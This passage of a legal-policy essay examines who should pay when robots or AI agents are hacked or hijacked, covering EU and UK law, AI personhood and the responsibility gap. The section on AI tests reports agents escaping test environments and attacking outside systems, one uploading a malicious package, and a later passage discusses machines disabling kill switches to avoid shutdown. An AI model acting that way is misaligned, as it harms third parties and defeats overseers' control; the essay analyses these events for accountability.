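The directive also addresses the argument that somebody else committed the crime. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's part does not reduce what the maker owes the victim. The directive's preamble gives the example of a hacker who exploits a vulnerability that made the product less safe than people could expect. Once the victim has established a defect and its link to her injury, the maker therefore can't rely on anything like the American defence of superseding cause. The warehouse's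 failure to update the robot wouldn't reduce her claim either, because the warehouse is also a third party.

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for injury and for damage to some property and personal data, but not for damage to property or data that they use only for work. A hospital that lost money because a hijacked AI agent deleted its records would have to claim under another law.

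Two sets of security rules help determine what counts as defective. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software or a network connection. Since September 2026, makers have had to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. From December 2027, they must not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and must normally supply security updates for at least five years. Cars fall under UN Regulation 155, which the EU applies but the United States does not. The regulation requires carmakers to have a certified process for finding and handling cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life. A claimant who shows that a product broke a safety requirement in rules like these may be able to use the presumption of defect.

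The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025. It would have made it easier to prove causation in negligence claims over AI, and would have helped in cases outside product liability, including claims by companies. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for such a law after AI agents caused harm during testing, before they went on sale. Product liability law fits that situation badly because it deals with products on the market.

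### AI tests that reached other people's computers

In California's lawsuit over OpenAI's July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the designer's own systems did the hacking. OpenAI can't blame an outside criminal, so the dispute is about what it should have foreseen and prevented.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, in an environment they could escape from. It also alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That total could include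 small lapses as well as serious ones, but the complaint describes other attacks on outside systems, including foreign government databases of health information.

The complaint makes a version of the argument about who can prevent harm most cheaply. It says that people with computers on the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves against an AI company's unsafe experiments. OpenAI could fix one test environment, while potential victims would have to secure millions of separate systems.

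California is suing OpenAI under its laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, not for a defective product. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health or safety. The state wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct and impose penalties. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, it also wants the court to make the company give up profits from its allegedly risky practices. It is not seeking damages on Hugging Face's behalf.

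Public nuisance law is unpredictable. In 2017 a California appeals court used it to hold paint companies liable for promoting lead paint they knew was harmful, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to a maker of opioid painkillers. The unfair-practices claim may be easier to prove, since it depends partly on whether OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were true.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards, created a way to identify agents that depart from its instructions, and published detailed reports, including independent ones. Those steps are relevant to whether a court needs to order more, but they don't show that the earlier precautions were adequate.

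The comparison with other labs is fair as a complaint about politics, but it would be a weak defence to a charge of negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugs had none, but Judge Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. If every lab had already found the problem, it would also be harder for any of them to call an escape unforeseeable.

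Other labs have had such incidents. Anthropic disclosed four between 30 July and 9 September 2026, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but that a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had acted recklessly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real.

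Anthropic's staff wrote the instructions and Anthropic was responsible for the tests, so a victim would have a strong argument that nobody else was better placed to prevent the harm. The precautions also seem easy to take. Before starting an agent that can hack, a developer can check from outside the test environment whether the agent can reach the internet, and a separate network block could stop it from connecting even if somebody got the settings wrong. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its mistakes. If a liability rule punished developers more for disclosing mistakes than for staying silent, it would be harder to learn from the next mistake.

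### The bills on AI developers' liability

A company hacked by an AI agent may have difficulty suing the developer under existing American law. It has no contract with the developer, and courts often refuse to make a careless defendant pay for a stranger's purely financial losses, such as sales lost while a website was down. Two proposals in Congress would help such companies.

The CLAIM Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for outsiders harmed by an AI system to sue its developer, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, goes further in some respects. Its discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).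 The sponsors published an outline on 19 November 2026 and, according to Targeted News Service, the draft on 2 December.

That clause clearly fits the break-in at Hugging Face, but it is less clear how it would apply to a hijacked agent. If "unintended" means unintended by the developer, the developer would answer for what an intruder made its model do, even if the intruder got in by stealing a customer's password. If it means that nobody intended the action, the clause would not cover a hijacking, because the intruder intended it. The sponsors could avoid years of litigation by saying which they mean. The better rule would probably cover hijackings that exploited a weakness in the model or its safeguards, but not those in which a customer left a password unprotected.

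*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning states could adopt stronger protections. A developer might therefore face both the federal rules and a suit like California's. Hashim and colleagues' main worry is that most of the bill's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. The bill has only one Republican supporter so far.

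### Software always has flaws

Software makers object that no amount of care removes every flaw. If a good team leaves one exploitable mistake in every 100,000 lines of code, a program with 10 million lines still has 100.

The objection is sound against a rule that treats every vulnerability as a defect, but neither American test does that. *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988) shows how a court can distinguish a vulnerability from a defect. In 1986 a woman in New York State died after taking Tylenol capsules that somebody had laced with cyanide, and her family's lawyers argued that the packaging was defective. A federal judge ruled for the makers because the packaging had three separate features to resist tampering and no package can keep out every determined criminal. A robot maker that had encrypted its connections, hired outside testers and fixed what they found could make a similar defense.

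The European directive is stricter, because reasonable care is not a defence. However, a product isn't defective merely because its maker later releases a better version or an update. Unless a member state decides otherwise, the maker also escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence might apply if attackers invented an entirely new way to break encryption, but not if the robot never required a password. Engineers have known about that mistake for decades, so it would not matter that the maker had not noticed it in this model.

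Inevitable flaws are also a reason to fit a failsafe. A maker that says it cannot find every bug should plan for what the machine will do if one gets through. It would be unfair to blame a carmaker for missing one bug in millions of lines of code, but much fairer to ask why that bug let a stranger control the brakes and why nothing outside the software could stop the car.

The Biden administration's strategy suggested a safe harbour, a rule that would protect companies from liability if they followed recognised methods for developing secure software. This would give makers more certainty than relying on a jury's view of probabilities. But companies might do only what those methods required, while attackers moved on to something they did not cover. As a compromise, the law could treat compliance as good evidence of care, which a victim could rebut by showing that the maker knew of a particular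 flaw and did not fix it.

### Small makers and volunteers

Security has large fixed costs, so strict rules burden small companies most. If testing and certifying a robot model costs $2 million, that comes to $20 per robot for a maker that sells 100,000 and $1,000 for one that sells 2,000. Large companies sometimes drop products too. Porsche stopped selling its petrol-powered Macan in the EU in 2024 because it did not think it worthwhile to redesign an ageing model to meet the UN's cybersecurity rules. Buyers lost a popular car, though its electronics predated those rules.

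A small company's robot can injure a worker as badly as a large company's, and the European directive makes both owe the victim the same compensation. The directive does let a manufacturer that uses a small company's software agree with that company not to recover the compensation from it. The manufacturer is usually better able to insure itself and to test the finished machine. The waiver doesn't help a small company that builds the whole robot.

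Open-source software, which anyone may use and change, raises a different problem because its authors are often unpaid. In 2024 an engineer at Microsoft found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression tool used in many Linux systems. The attacker had spent more than two years winning the trust of the volunteer who maintained the tool. Making that volunteer pay for the harm would be cruel and would discourage others from sharing their work.

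The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a robot it sells is still liable for the robot. This division is sensible because the company earns money from the product, can inspect the code and can decide not to use it. The division is harder to apply to a large AI company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services, because the company would probably have to argue about whether giving the model away was a commercial activity.

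The directive ties a maker's continuing responsibility to its ability to supply updates, so the maker of a cheap robot that nobody can update might be less liable for problems that appear later, even though the robot would be more dangerous. The Cyber Resilience Act should limit this by requiring updates, but that requirement ends with the support period, and many industrial machines last for 20 years. A maker that has gone out of business can't issue a fix, which leaves only the owner to decide whether the machine is still safe to run.

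## The view that the operator or owner should answer

Once a warehouse company has bought a robot from its maker, the company's daily decisions affect how dangerous the robot is. It chooses whether people walk near the robot, which network the robot joins, who has the passwords and when to install a fix. It also keeps the money the robot saves. Those who think the operator should be liable first argue that whoever runs a risk for profit should pay when it goes wrong, and can then try to recover the money from the maker or the attacker. Holding the operator liable first also helps the victim, who knows whose warehouse she was in but might need years to find out which supplier wrote the faulty code.

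An expert group advising the European Commission took a similar view in 2019. The law firm Gowling WLG quotes its recommendation that strict liability should fall on the person who controls the risk of operating a new digital technology and benefits from it. The recommendation covers technology that people use outside private spaces and that can typically cause significant harm. If another company keeps changing the machine's features remotely and has more control over the risk than the owner, the group would make that company liable instead. Under this approach, the company running the fleet would probably be liable for a driverless taxi, while the maker might be liable for a private car that it updates every week.

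### Carelessness and keeping

An operator can be liable because it was careless, or simply because it had custody of the machine. A warehouse operator that ignored a security fix for months was probably negligent. If it installed every fix on the day of release and an intruder still got in, an injured visitor would need a rule of strict liability to recover damages from the operator.

In most of the United States, workers' compensation insurance already pays injured employees' medical bills and part of their wages without proof of fault, and in return they usually cannot sue their employer for negligence. The choice of liability rule therefore matters most to visitors, delivery drivers and passers-by.

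Older law on dangerous property gives this view only limited support. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English mill owner had to pay when his reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, although only his contractors had been careless. But in *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), somebody blocked a washbasin and left the tap running, and the water ruined a tenant's stock on a lower floor. The court held that the building's owner was not liable because the flood was the malicious act of a stranger. A hacker is also a malicious stranger, so lawmakers who want operators or owners to pay for hacks need to say so in legislation.

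The economist Steven Shavell gave a reason for strict liability in 1980. Suppose a delivery robot saves a company $30,000 a year but, even with every reasonable precaution, causes an average of $40,000 of harm to passers-by. Under a negligence rule the company pays nothing, so it keeps the robot even though the robot does more harm than good. Under strict liability the company would lose $10,000 a year and stop using it. The argument is weaker when outsiders get much of the benefit. A company that replaces dangerous human drivers with driverless buses would pay for every injury the buses cause but receive nothing for the injuries they prevent.

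### Britain: the insurer pays first

Under the UK's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate anyone injured, including people in the vehicle. Nobody has to prove carelessness or a defect. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, which will often be the manufacturer.

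The Act makes two exceptions for software. A policy may limit or exclude what the insurer owes an insured person if the accident was the direct result of:

- software changes that the policy prohibited and that the person made or knew about
- a failure to install an update that the person knew, or ought to have known, was safety-critical

An update is safety-critical if using the vehicle without it would be unsafe. If the insured person hasn't installed such an update, the insurer must still compensate third parties, but it can reclaim the money from the insured person as far as the policy allows. Suppose an owner ignores warnings about an update for a month, and a hacker then uses the flaw it would have fixed to crash the car, injuring the owner and a cyclist. The insurer might owe the owner nothing. It would pay the cyclist, say, £200,000 and could then try to recover that from the owner,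 though an owner with £15,000 in savings could not repay much.

Channon and Marson, in *The Liability for Cybersecurity Breaches of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, object that owners may not understand which updates matter. They also cite an argument that a car is defective if it detects that a safety-critical update is missing and still lets its owner switch on automated driving. This is a good objection. The maker could lock the automated mode until the owner installs the update, which is a much milder penalty than a £200,000 bill.

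It is less clear whether the Act covers a hijacked car. A vehicle is "driving itself" only if no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it, and a hacker who steers it from a laptop is an individual. Channon and Marson write that this wording, on its face, excludes hacked vehicles. However, the government's consultation before the Act and the debates in Parliament show that ministers meant to include them. Courts have also long required ordinary motor insurance to protect the victims of drivers who cause harm on purpose.

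The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* keeps the rule that insurers pay first but gives companies more responsibility. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how the vehicle drives. Journeys with nobody in charge on board need a licensed operator. A person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. According to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, ministers can issue a redress notice if one of these companies breaks a regulatory requirement and road users suffer loss or "annoyance".

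The 2024 Act also makes the insurer's duty depend on an insured person using the vehicle at the time. If a hacker is steering an empty robotaxi, the fleet company may argue that it was no longer using the vehicle. If that argument succeeded, the victim would have to rely on the rules for stolen and uninsured vehicles. Parliament could remove both doubts by stating that a hijacked vehicle counts as driving itself and as still being used by its operator.

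Most of the 2024 Act needs further regulations before it takes effect, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Digital Policy Alert reports that one part, which has applied since 1 January 2026, extends the offence of tampering with a vehicle to its software. This makes it easier to prosecute someone who hacks a car but does not provide compensation for the victim.

### Germany: the keeper pays

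Under section 7 of Germany's Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a motor vehicle must compensate anyone injured by its operation, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. The keeper is whoever runs the vehicle at their own expense and decides how to use it, which may be a leasing customer rather than the legal owner. The main defence is force majeure, an outside event so extraordinary that no reasonable care could have prevented it. Strict liability for deaths and injuries is capped at €5 million per accident, or €10 million if an automated system was driving. Keepers must have insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer.

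Section 7 also makes anyone who uses a vehicle without the keeper's knowledge and consent, such as a joyrider, liable in the keeper's place. The keeper remains liable too if their own fault made the use possible, for example because they left the key in the ignition.

A hacker who drives a car by remote control fits this rule fairly well, since he decides where it goes, as a thief would. A password the keeper never changed or an update they ignored might be the modern equivalent of a key left in the ignition. But a hacker who only disables the brakes while the keeper is driving has not obviously "used" the car. The keeper is still using it, so the ordinary rule should apply. Force majeure is a weak defence, because hacking is a known risk of connected cars.

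The likely results differ with the method of attack:

| Attack | British insurer under the 2018 Act | German keeper |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker steers the car remotely | Doubtful on the wording, though ministers meant to cover it | Liable only if at fault for letting the hacker in |
| Hacker alters the software, and the car then drives itself into someone | Pays | Probably liable |
| False sensor signals make the car crash | Pays | Liable |

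It would be odd for a pedestrian's compensation to depend on whether the hacker steered the car or sabotaged it. In Germany, she is more likely to go without an ordinary insurance payment if the hacker steered, because liability insurers need not cover an attacker's deliberate harm, and she might then depend on a compensation fund. The joyrider rule made sense when a thief had to sit in the car and police had a fair chance of catching him. For remote attacks, it would be better for the keeper to remain liable, with insurance, and for the insurer to pursue the hacker.

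### Companies that deploy AI agents

A company that deploys an AI agent decides what the agent can access, though it usually did not build the model. Suppose a shop lets its agent issue refunds of up to €50 each, and no more than 100 a day without a manager's approval. A hijacker can then steal at most €5,000 a day. If the shop gives the agent unrestricted access to its bank account, the hijacker could take everything in it. The model's developer has no say in that choice, which is a strong reason for the shop to answer first.

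Deployers have been held liable for their systems' ordinary errors. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$650 in damages after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The case did not involve a hacker, so a company whose agent had been hijacked could still argue that it had taken reasonable precautions.

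Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets out duties for organisations that deploy high-risk systems. They must:

- follow the supplier's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it
- monitor the system, and suspend its use if it presents a risk
- report serious incidents
- keep the logs under their control for at least six months

These are sensible precautions against hijacking, and the logs could help to prove who did what. But the EU has moved to postpone these duties along with the Act's stop-button rule, and many agents that issue refunds or write code are not high-risk under the Act. The Act also gives victims no right to compensation, so they would have to bring a claim under national law and use a breach of these duties as evidence.

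Contracts largely determine how losses are divided between the deployer and its supplier, especially since companies cannot claim under the EU's new product liability directive. Suppliers commonly cap their liability at the customer's fees for the previous year. Under such a cap, if a business pays $60,000 a year for an agent and a hijacking costs it $2 million, it would recover at most 3% of the loss, even if the supplier's carelessness let the intruder in. Large customers can negotiate a higher cap or a promise to cover third parties' claims, but small businesses usually have to accept the standard terms.

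### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation. Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) recounts the company's explanation. In September, an engineer looking for a new job downloaded malicious code after an interview with a fictitious company. On 20 October, the attackers used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets, the systems that hold customers' crypto. Nine days later, they used those machines to start the theft.

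Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the AI tool was the only new element in the hack and that the other steps needed no AI (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). If the tool could reach sensitive machines without a second person's approval, its permissions were too wide. The last theft came nearly four hours after the first. Binance was slowed by having to build new procedures to revoke the attackers' authorisations, which only Binance, as the operator, could have prepared in advance.

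Binance (2026) said it was covering the loss from its own treasury, part of an insurance fund for its futures business and part of SAFU, its emergency reserve for users. By 12 November it had replaced everything stolen, according to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*. Customers still could not make withdrawals for a time, and they now have less protection against another theft. *Binance SAFU Fund Is Half Spent After the Hack* (Stone, 2026) reports that about $580 million remained in SAFU and that Binance had given no date for refilling it.

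Binance's final loss is uncertain. According to Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026), the authorities and private companies had frozen more than $2.7 billion by 12 November, and the US government had court permission to seize or restrain over $1.2 billion of it. A judge normally decides who has a valid claim to seized money. Binance will have lost about $3.6 billion if it gets back the whole $2.7 billion, or about $5.1 billion if it gets back only the $1.2 billion.

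The case shows that an operator can be the best party to absorb a loss, but Binance paid without a court order. It had the money, and its business depended on customers' trust. Mt. Gox, once the largest bitcoin exchange, went bankrupt in 2014 after hackers emptied it, and its customers waited almost ten years for repayments to begin.

A Binance customer can also be the operator. In August 2026 the exchange launched Agent OS, which lets customers' AI agents trade on their accounts. It has no built-in loss limits, according to the OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), so customers have to set limits on their own subaccounts. A customer with $50,000 who gives an agent a subaccount holding $1,000 can lose at most $1,000 if the agent is hijacked. Without a limit, the customer could lose all $50,000 and might have a weak claim against Binance. It would be fairer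 for Binance to set a low limit by default and let experienced traders raise it.

### Blame without control

Critics object that operators are blamed for things they could not control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the system and its makers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot abruptly handed control to pilots who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes.

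The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 fits the pattern. A self-driving Uber test car hit her while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone. Investigators blamed Vasquez's inattention but also criticised Uber's safety management. The car's built-in emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software drove. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

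A hack makes this unfairness worse, because an intruder can make the screen look normal to the person supervising the machine. It would also be easy to treat the Binance engineer who fell for the fake interview as a crumple zone, although a company should expect some employees to fall for such tricks. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, also cautions against blaming the company too readily, because the attackers were extraordinarily skilled at getting past its layers of permissions.

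Elish's objection is strong against punishing an employee but much weaker against making the company pay, because the company chose the machine and the working conditions. Small operators are a harder case, because a café owner who rents an ordering agent that runs on the supplier's servers may have no more control over its security than Vasquez had over Uber's software.

Defenders of operator liability reply that insurance can separate payment from blame. Under the British scheme, the injured cyclist gets compensation before anyone decides who was at fault. If hijackings cost £20 million a year across a million cars, each owner would pay about £20 a year in premiums, and nobody would need to blame the owner of a hacked car. The separation isn't complete, because an insurer that reclaims its money over a missed update has to show what the owner knew or should have known. Insurance also doesn't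 spare a convicted safety driver from a criminal sentence.

The reply works best where insurance is compulsory, which it generally isn't for AI agents. Since January 2026, American insurers have also had standard clauses they can use to exclude generative AI claims from general business policies. A shop could therefore run an agent without the insurance or money to compensate anyone the agent harms, although the law would not let it run a delivery van that way.

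## The view that the system itself could be responsible

When neither the maker nor the owner of a robot could have controlled what it did, some philosophers and lawyers consider holding the robot itself responsible. They make three claims: that a machine can deserve moral blame, that it can be guilty of a crime, and that it can be a legal person that can own assets and pay damages. Someone can accept one of these and reject the others. For example, a five-year-old can own a house, but no court would convict her of burglary, and a company can pay a fine although nobody thinks it has feelings.

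Legal personhood is the least demanding of the three. Liebman (2026) explains in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that, under the dominant theory, a legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties, and that ships and towns already qualify. A rival theory treats personhood as a bundle of separate rights and duties. Lawmakers who took that view could let a robot hold money without letting it vote.

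### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the principle that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely what to do. The maker of an ordinary product passes control to the user through the instructions. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

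Machines that keep learning after they are sold disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop to save its battery, and then runs into a child. Nobody programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy. Better engineering would not remove all such errors, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias thinks society will not give up these machines and so has to deal with harm that nobody could control.

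Matthias's principle about control holds for blame but not for compensation. In Germany, for example, a car's keeper can owe compensation without having done anything wrong. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, though he accepts that insurance and taxes can spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

The claim that nobody could predict the harm is also too strong. The dog's maker could not know that this dog would hit this child, but it could expect a robot that changes its own gait to run into people sometimes, and it could have limited the speed. Matthias answers, correctly, that a statistic is no guarantee against a particular error, but people can deserve blame for taking a bad risk without foreseeing exactly how it will turn out. Even if we need machines that learn, not every part of them has to learn, and a fixed speed limit would have protected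 the child whatever the dog learned.

A smaller gap remains when a well-designed machine is used carefully and still hurts someone. Kızılırmak examines whether criminal law should treat some risks from useful autonomous systems as permissible, in which case nobody would be guilty. That seems acceptable if the victim gets compensation.

### Sparrow's argument about weapons

Compensation is less of an answer in war. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps to frighten others. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

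- The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and a machine that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged.
- The officer who launched it accepted a risk, as with artillery, but the more the machine really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame her for its choices.
- The machine cannot suffer in a way that would make punishment meaningful.

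Sparrow argues that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons.

The argument depends on what "autonomous" means. If it means only that the weapon is hard to predict, Sparrow accepts that the officer may still be responsible. If it means that the weapon understands and chooses its own ends, it begins to seem that we could blame the weapon itself. Sparrow needs a category of weapons between these two, and compares them to child soldiers, who make real decisions without being fully responsible for them. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects that category as incoherent, arguing that anything that makes genuine decisions must be responsible for them.

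The example of child soldiers is a good answer to that objection, but it also suggests a way to close the gap. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting and using children under 15. The court did not need to decide who was to blame for each shot a child fired. Similarly, an officer could be held responsible for deciding to use a weapon that she knew might attack people who had surrendered.

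Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone of sufficiently high standing sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. This arrangement weakens Sparrow's complaint about unfairness, at least for a general who was free to refuse. A lieutenant under orders has less choice. But although the general can promise to explain herself, resign or pay, she cannot make herself guilty of intending a massacre she did not intend.

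Promises to accept liability work better for deciding who pays compensation. According to Axios' *A brave new world*, Volvo, Google and Mercedes have said they would accept full liability for what their cars do in autonomous mode. An injured pedestrian would then not need to show who was to blame. Such a promise should state whether it covers a hacked car.

### Whether a machine could commit a crime

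Hallevy argues that an advanced robot could itself be guilty of a crime, although he would treat a less advanced one that merely carries out a criminal's plan as an innocent agent. Most serious crimes require an act and a state of mind. On his account, a robot acts when it moves its arm. It has knowledge if it takes in facts through its sensors and analyses them, and it has intent if it acts to achieve a goal. Few crimes require an emotion such as hatred, so a robot without feelings could still meet every element of most offences. Its programmer could be guilty as well.

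These definitions are too broad. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a target and turns on the heating to reach it, but nobody thinks it intends anything in the criminal sense. An AI agent that writes out a plan to steal money is a much better candidate for intent. But intent matters in criminal law largely because it shows that a person could have seen why the act was wrong and did it anyway. A written plan is evidence that the system had a goal, but it doesn't show whether the system understood any reason not to pursue it.

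Punishment is harder still. Axios reports Hallevy's suggestions that a court could switch off a guilty AI system for a time, as a kind of prison sentence, or make it do community service such as cleaning the streets. Sparrow also considers docking a robot's wages, but argues that none of this is punishment unless the machine suffers in a way that we take seriously. That means we would have to feel that we had wronged it and owed it something if we later found that it was innocent. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

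Punishment is also meant to deter crime and prevent repeat offences. Engineers can prevent repeats without a trial, by retraining the model or shutting it down. The threat of shutdown can deter a machine only if the machine acts to avoid being shut down, and such a machine also has a reason to disable its kill switch. Designers who want a system to accept shutdown should therefore not build one that this threat would deter. Shutting down one copy of an agent also achieves little if a thousand others would do the same thing.

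### Electronic persons

The European Parliament considered legal personhood for robots in a resolution of 16 February 2017, which grew out of a report by Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg. Parliament asked the European Commission to study several ways of compensating people harmed by robots. These included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused.

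In April 2018, 156 experts from 14 European countries objected in an open letter to the Commission that the proposal overestimated what even advanced robots could do. They also argued that a legal status modelled on that of human beings would give robots human rights, such as a right to dignity, while one modelled on that of companies would still need people behind the robot to represent and direct it.

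The Commission did not adopt the idea. The expert group that advised it in 2019 found no need to make machines legal persons, because people and companies could bear the liability. In October 2020 the Parliament reversed itself and asked for new rules making clear that AI systems have no legal personality.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that powerful people could exploit such a status, a concern that Liebman also records. Suppose a delivery company registers each of its robots as a separate person with €20,000 in its account. If a robot injures someone who is owed €1 million in damages, and the law treats the robot as the only wrongdoer, the victim can collect only 2% of that amount.

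Companies create the same danger, since their shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. The law limits abuse by requiring insurance for some activities and by letting courts hold owners liable when they use a company as a sham. Similar rules could make electronic persons safer. But a law that required €1 million of insurance for every robot would protect victims whether or not the robot was a legal person.

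The company analogy can also support holding an AI system responsible. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) points out that companies respond to fines without being conscious. They respond because they act through people who fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders. An advanced AI agent might instead have its own goals and need money and computing power to pursue them, so a court could influence it by taking those resources away. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that such agents should be able to own property and make contracts, partly so that the law can hold them to account.

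This is the best argument for limited personhood, but it applies only to agents with stable goals that money would serve. A shop's refund agent has no use for savings, so if it were fined €5,000, the shop would in practice pay. Personhood could also help a dangerous system accumulate wealth, and if it included the right to vote, a company could create voters by copying software. AI Frontiers acknowledges these risks and argues that today's language models probably should not be legal persons, but that lawmakers should keep the option open.

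### American states that forbid it

Several states have ruled out that option, at least for now. Idaho acted first, in 2022, with a bill that passed the House 50 to 17 and the Senate 30 to 5, according to the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022). The text in Justia's *Section 5-346* (2023) denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", but does not affect companies. AI was a side issue in the bill. Liebman recounts that its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

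The later laws differ in strength. North Dakota's 2023 law only excludes AI from the general definition of "person" in the state's code (North Dakota Legislative Assembly, *House Bill No. 1361*). Utah's 2024 law forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI. In April 2026, Tennessee adopted a definition of "person" that excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" (FastDemocracy, *HB 849*). The bill's sponsors had pointed to chatbots on election ballots, robot chief executives and the suicides of people attached to AI companions (Tennessee House Republicans, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026).

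AI Frontiers counts bills to deny AI personhood in 12 states since 2022. Some also declare that AI is not conscious or that it cannot marry, own property or bear responsibility for harm. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer (SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). Oklahoma's House passed the bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it was not among the four laws that AI Frontiers counted in September.

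*Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a survey of the bills, attributes the bans partly to a fear that companies will use their AI tools as scapegoats. Bryson and her colleagues had much the same worry. The survey argues that courts can already hold several parties liable for the same harm, and that a ban does nothing to make companies more accountable. This seems right, because AI systems had no legal personhood to lose. The worker injured by a hijacked robot can sue the same people in Idaho after the ban as before it.

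The bans mainly stop judges from recognising AI as a person on their own initiative. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) overstates their effect when it objects that every such law settles the question permanently. A later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, though this may be politically difficult. The bans also do not stop a state from requiring insurance for robots.

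### What changes when the machine is hacked

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that some machine can deserve blame. If an intruder takes it over, its position resembles that of a person whom somebody has forced, tricked or drugged. The closest comparison depends on the attack:

| What the attacker does | Closest human case | Effect on blame |
|---|---|---|
| Steers the machine by remote control | Someone grabs your arm and hits a bystander with it | Removes it, because you did not act |
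| Feeds it false sensor readings | Someone switches a patient's medicine for poison before you give it | Removes it, unless you ignored obvious signs |
| Rewrites its goals | Someone secretly drugs you | Usually reduces it |
| Threatens to delete it unless it obeys | Someone threatens to kill you unless you obey | Reduces it, less so if the harm is grave |

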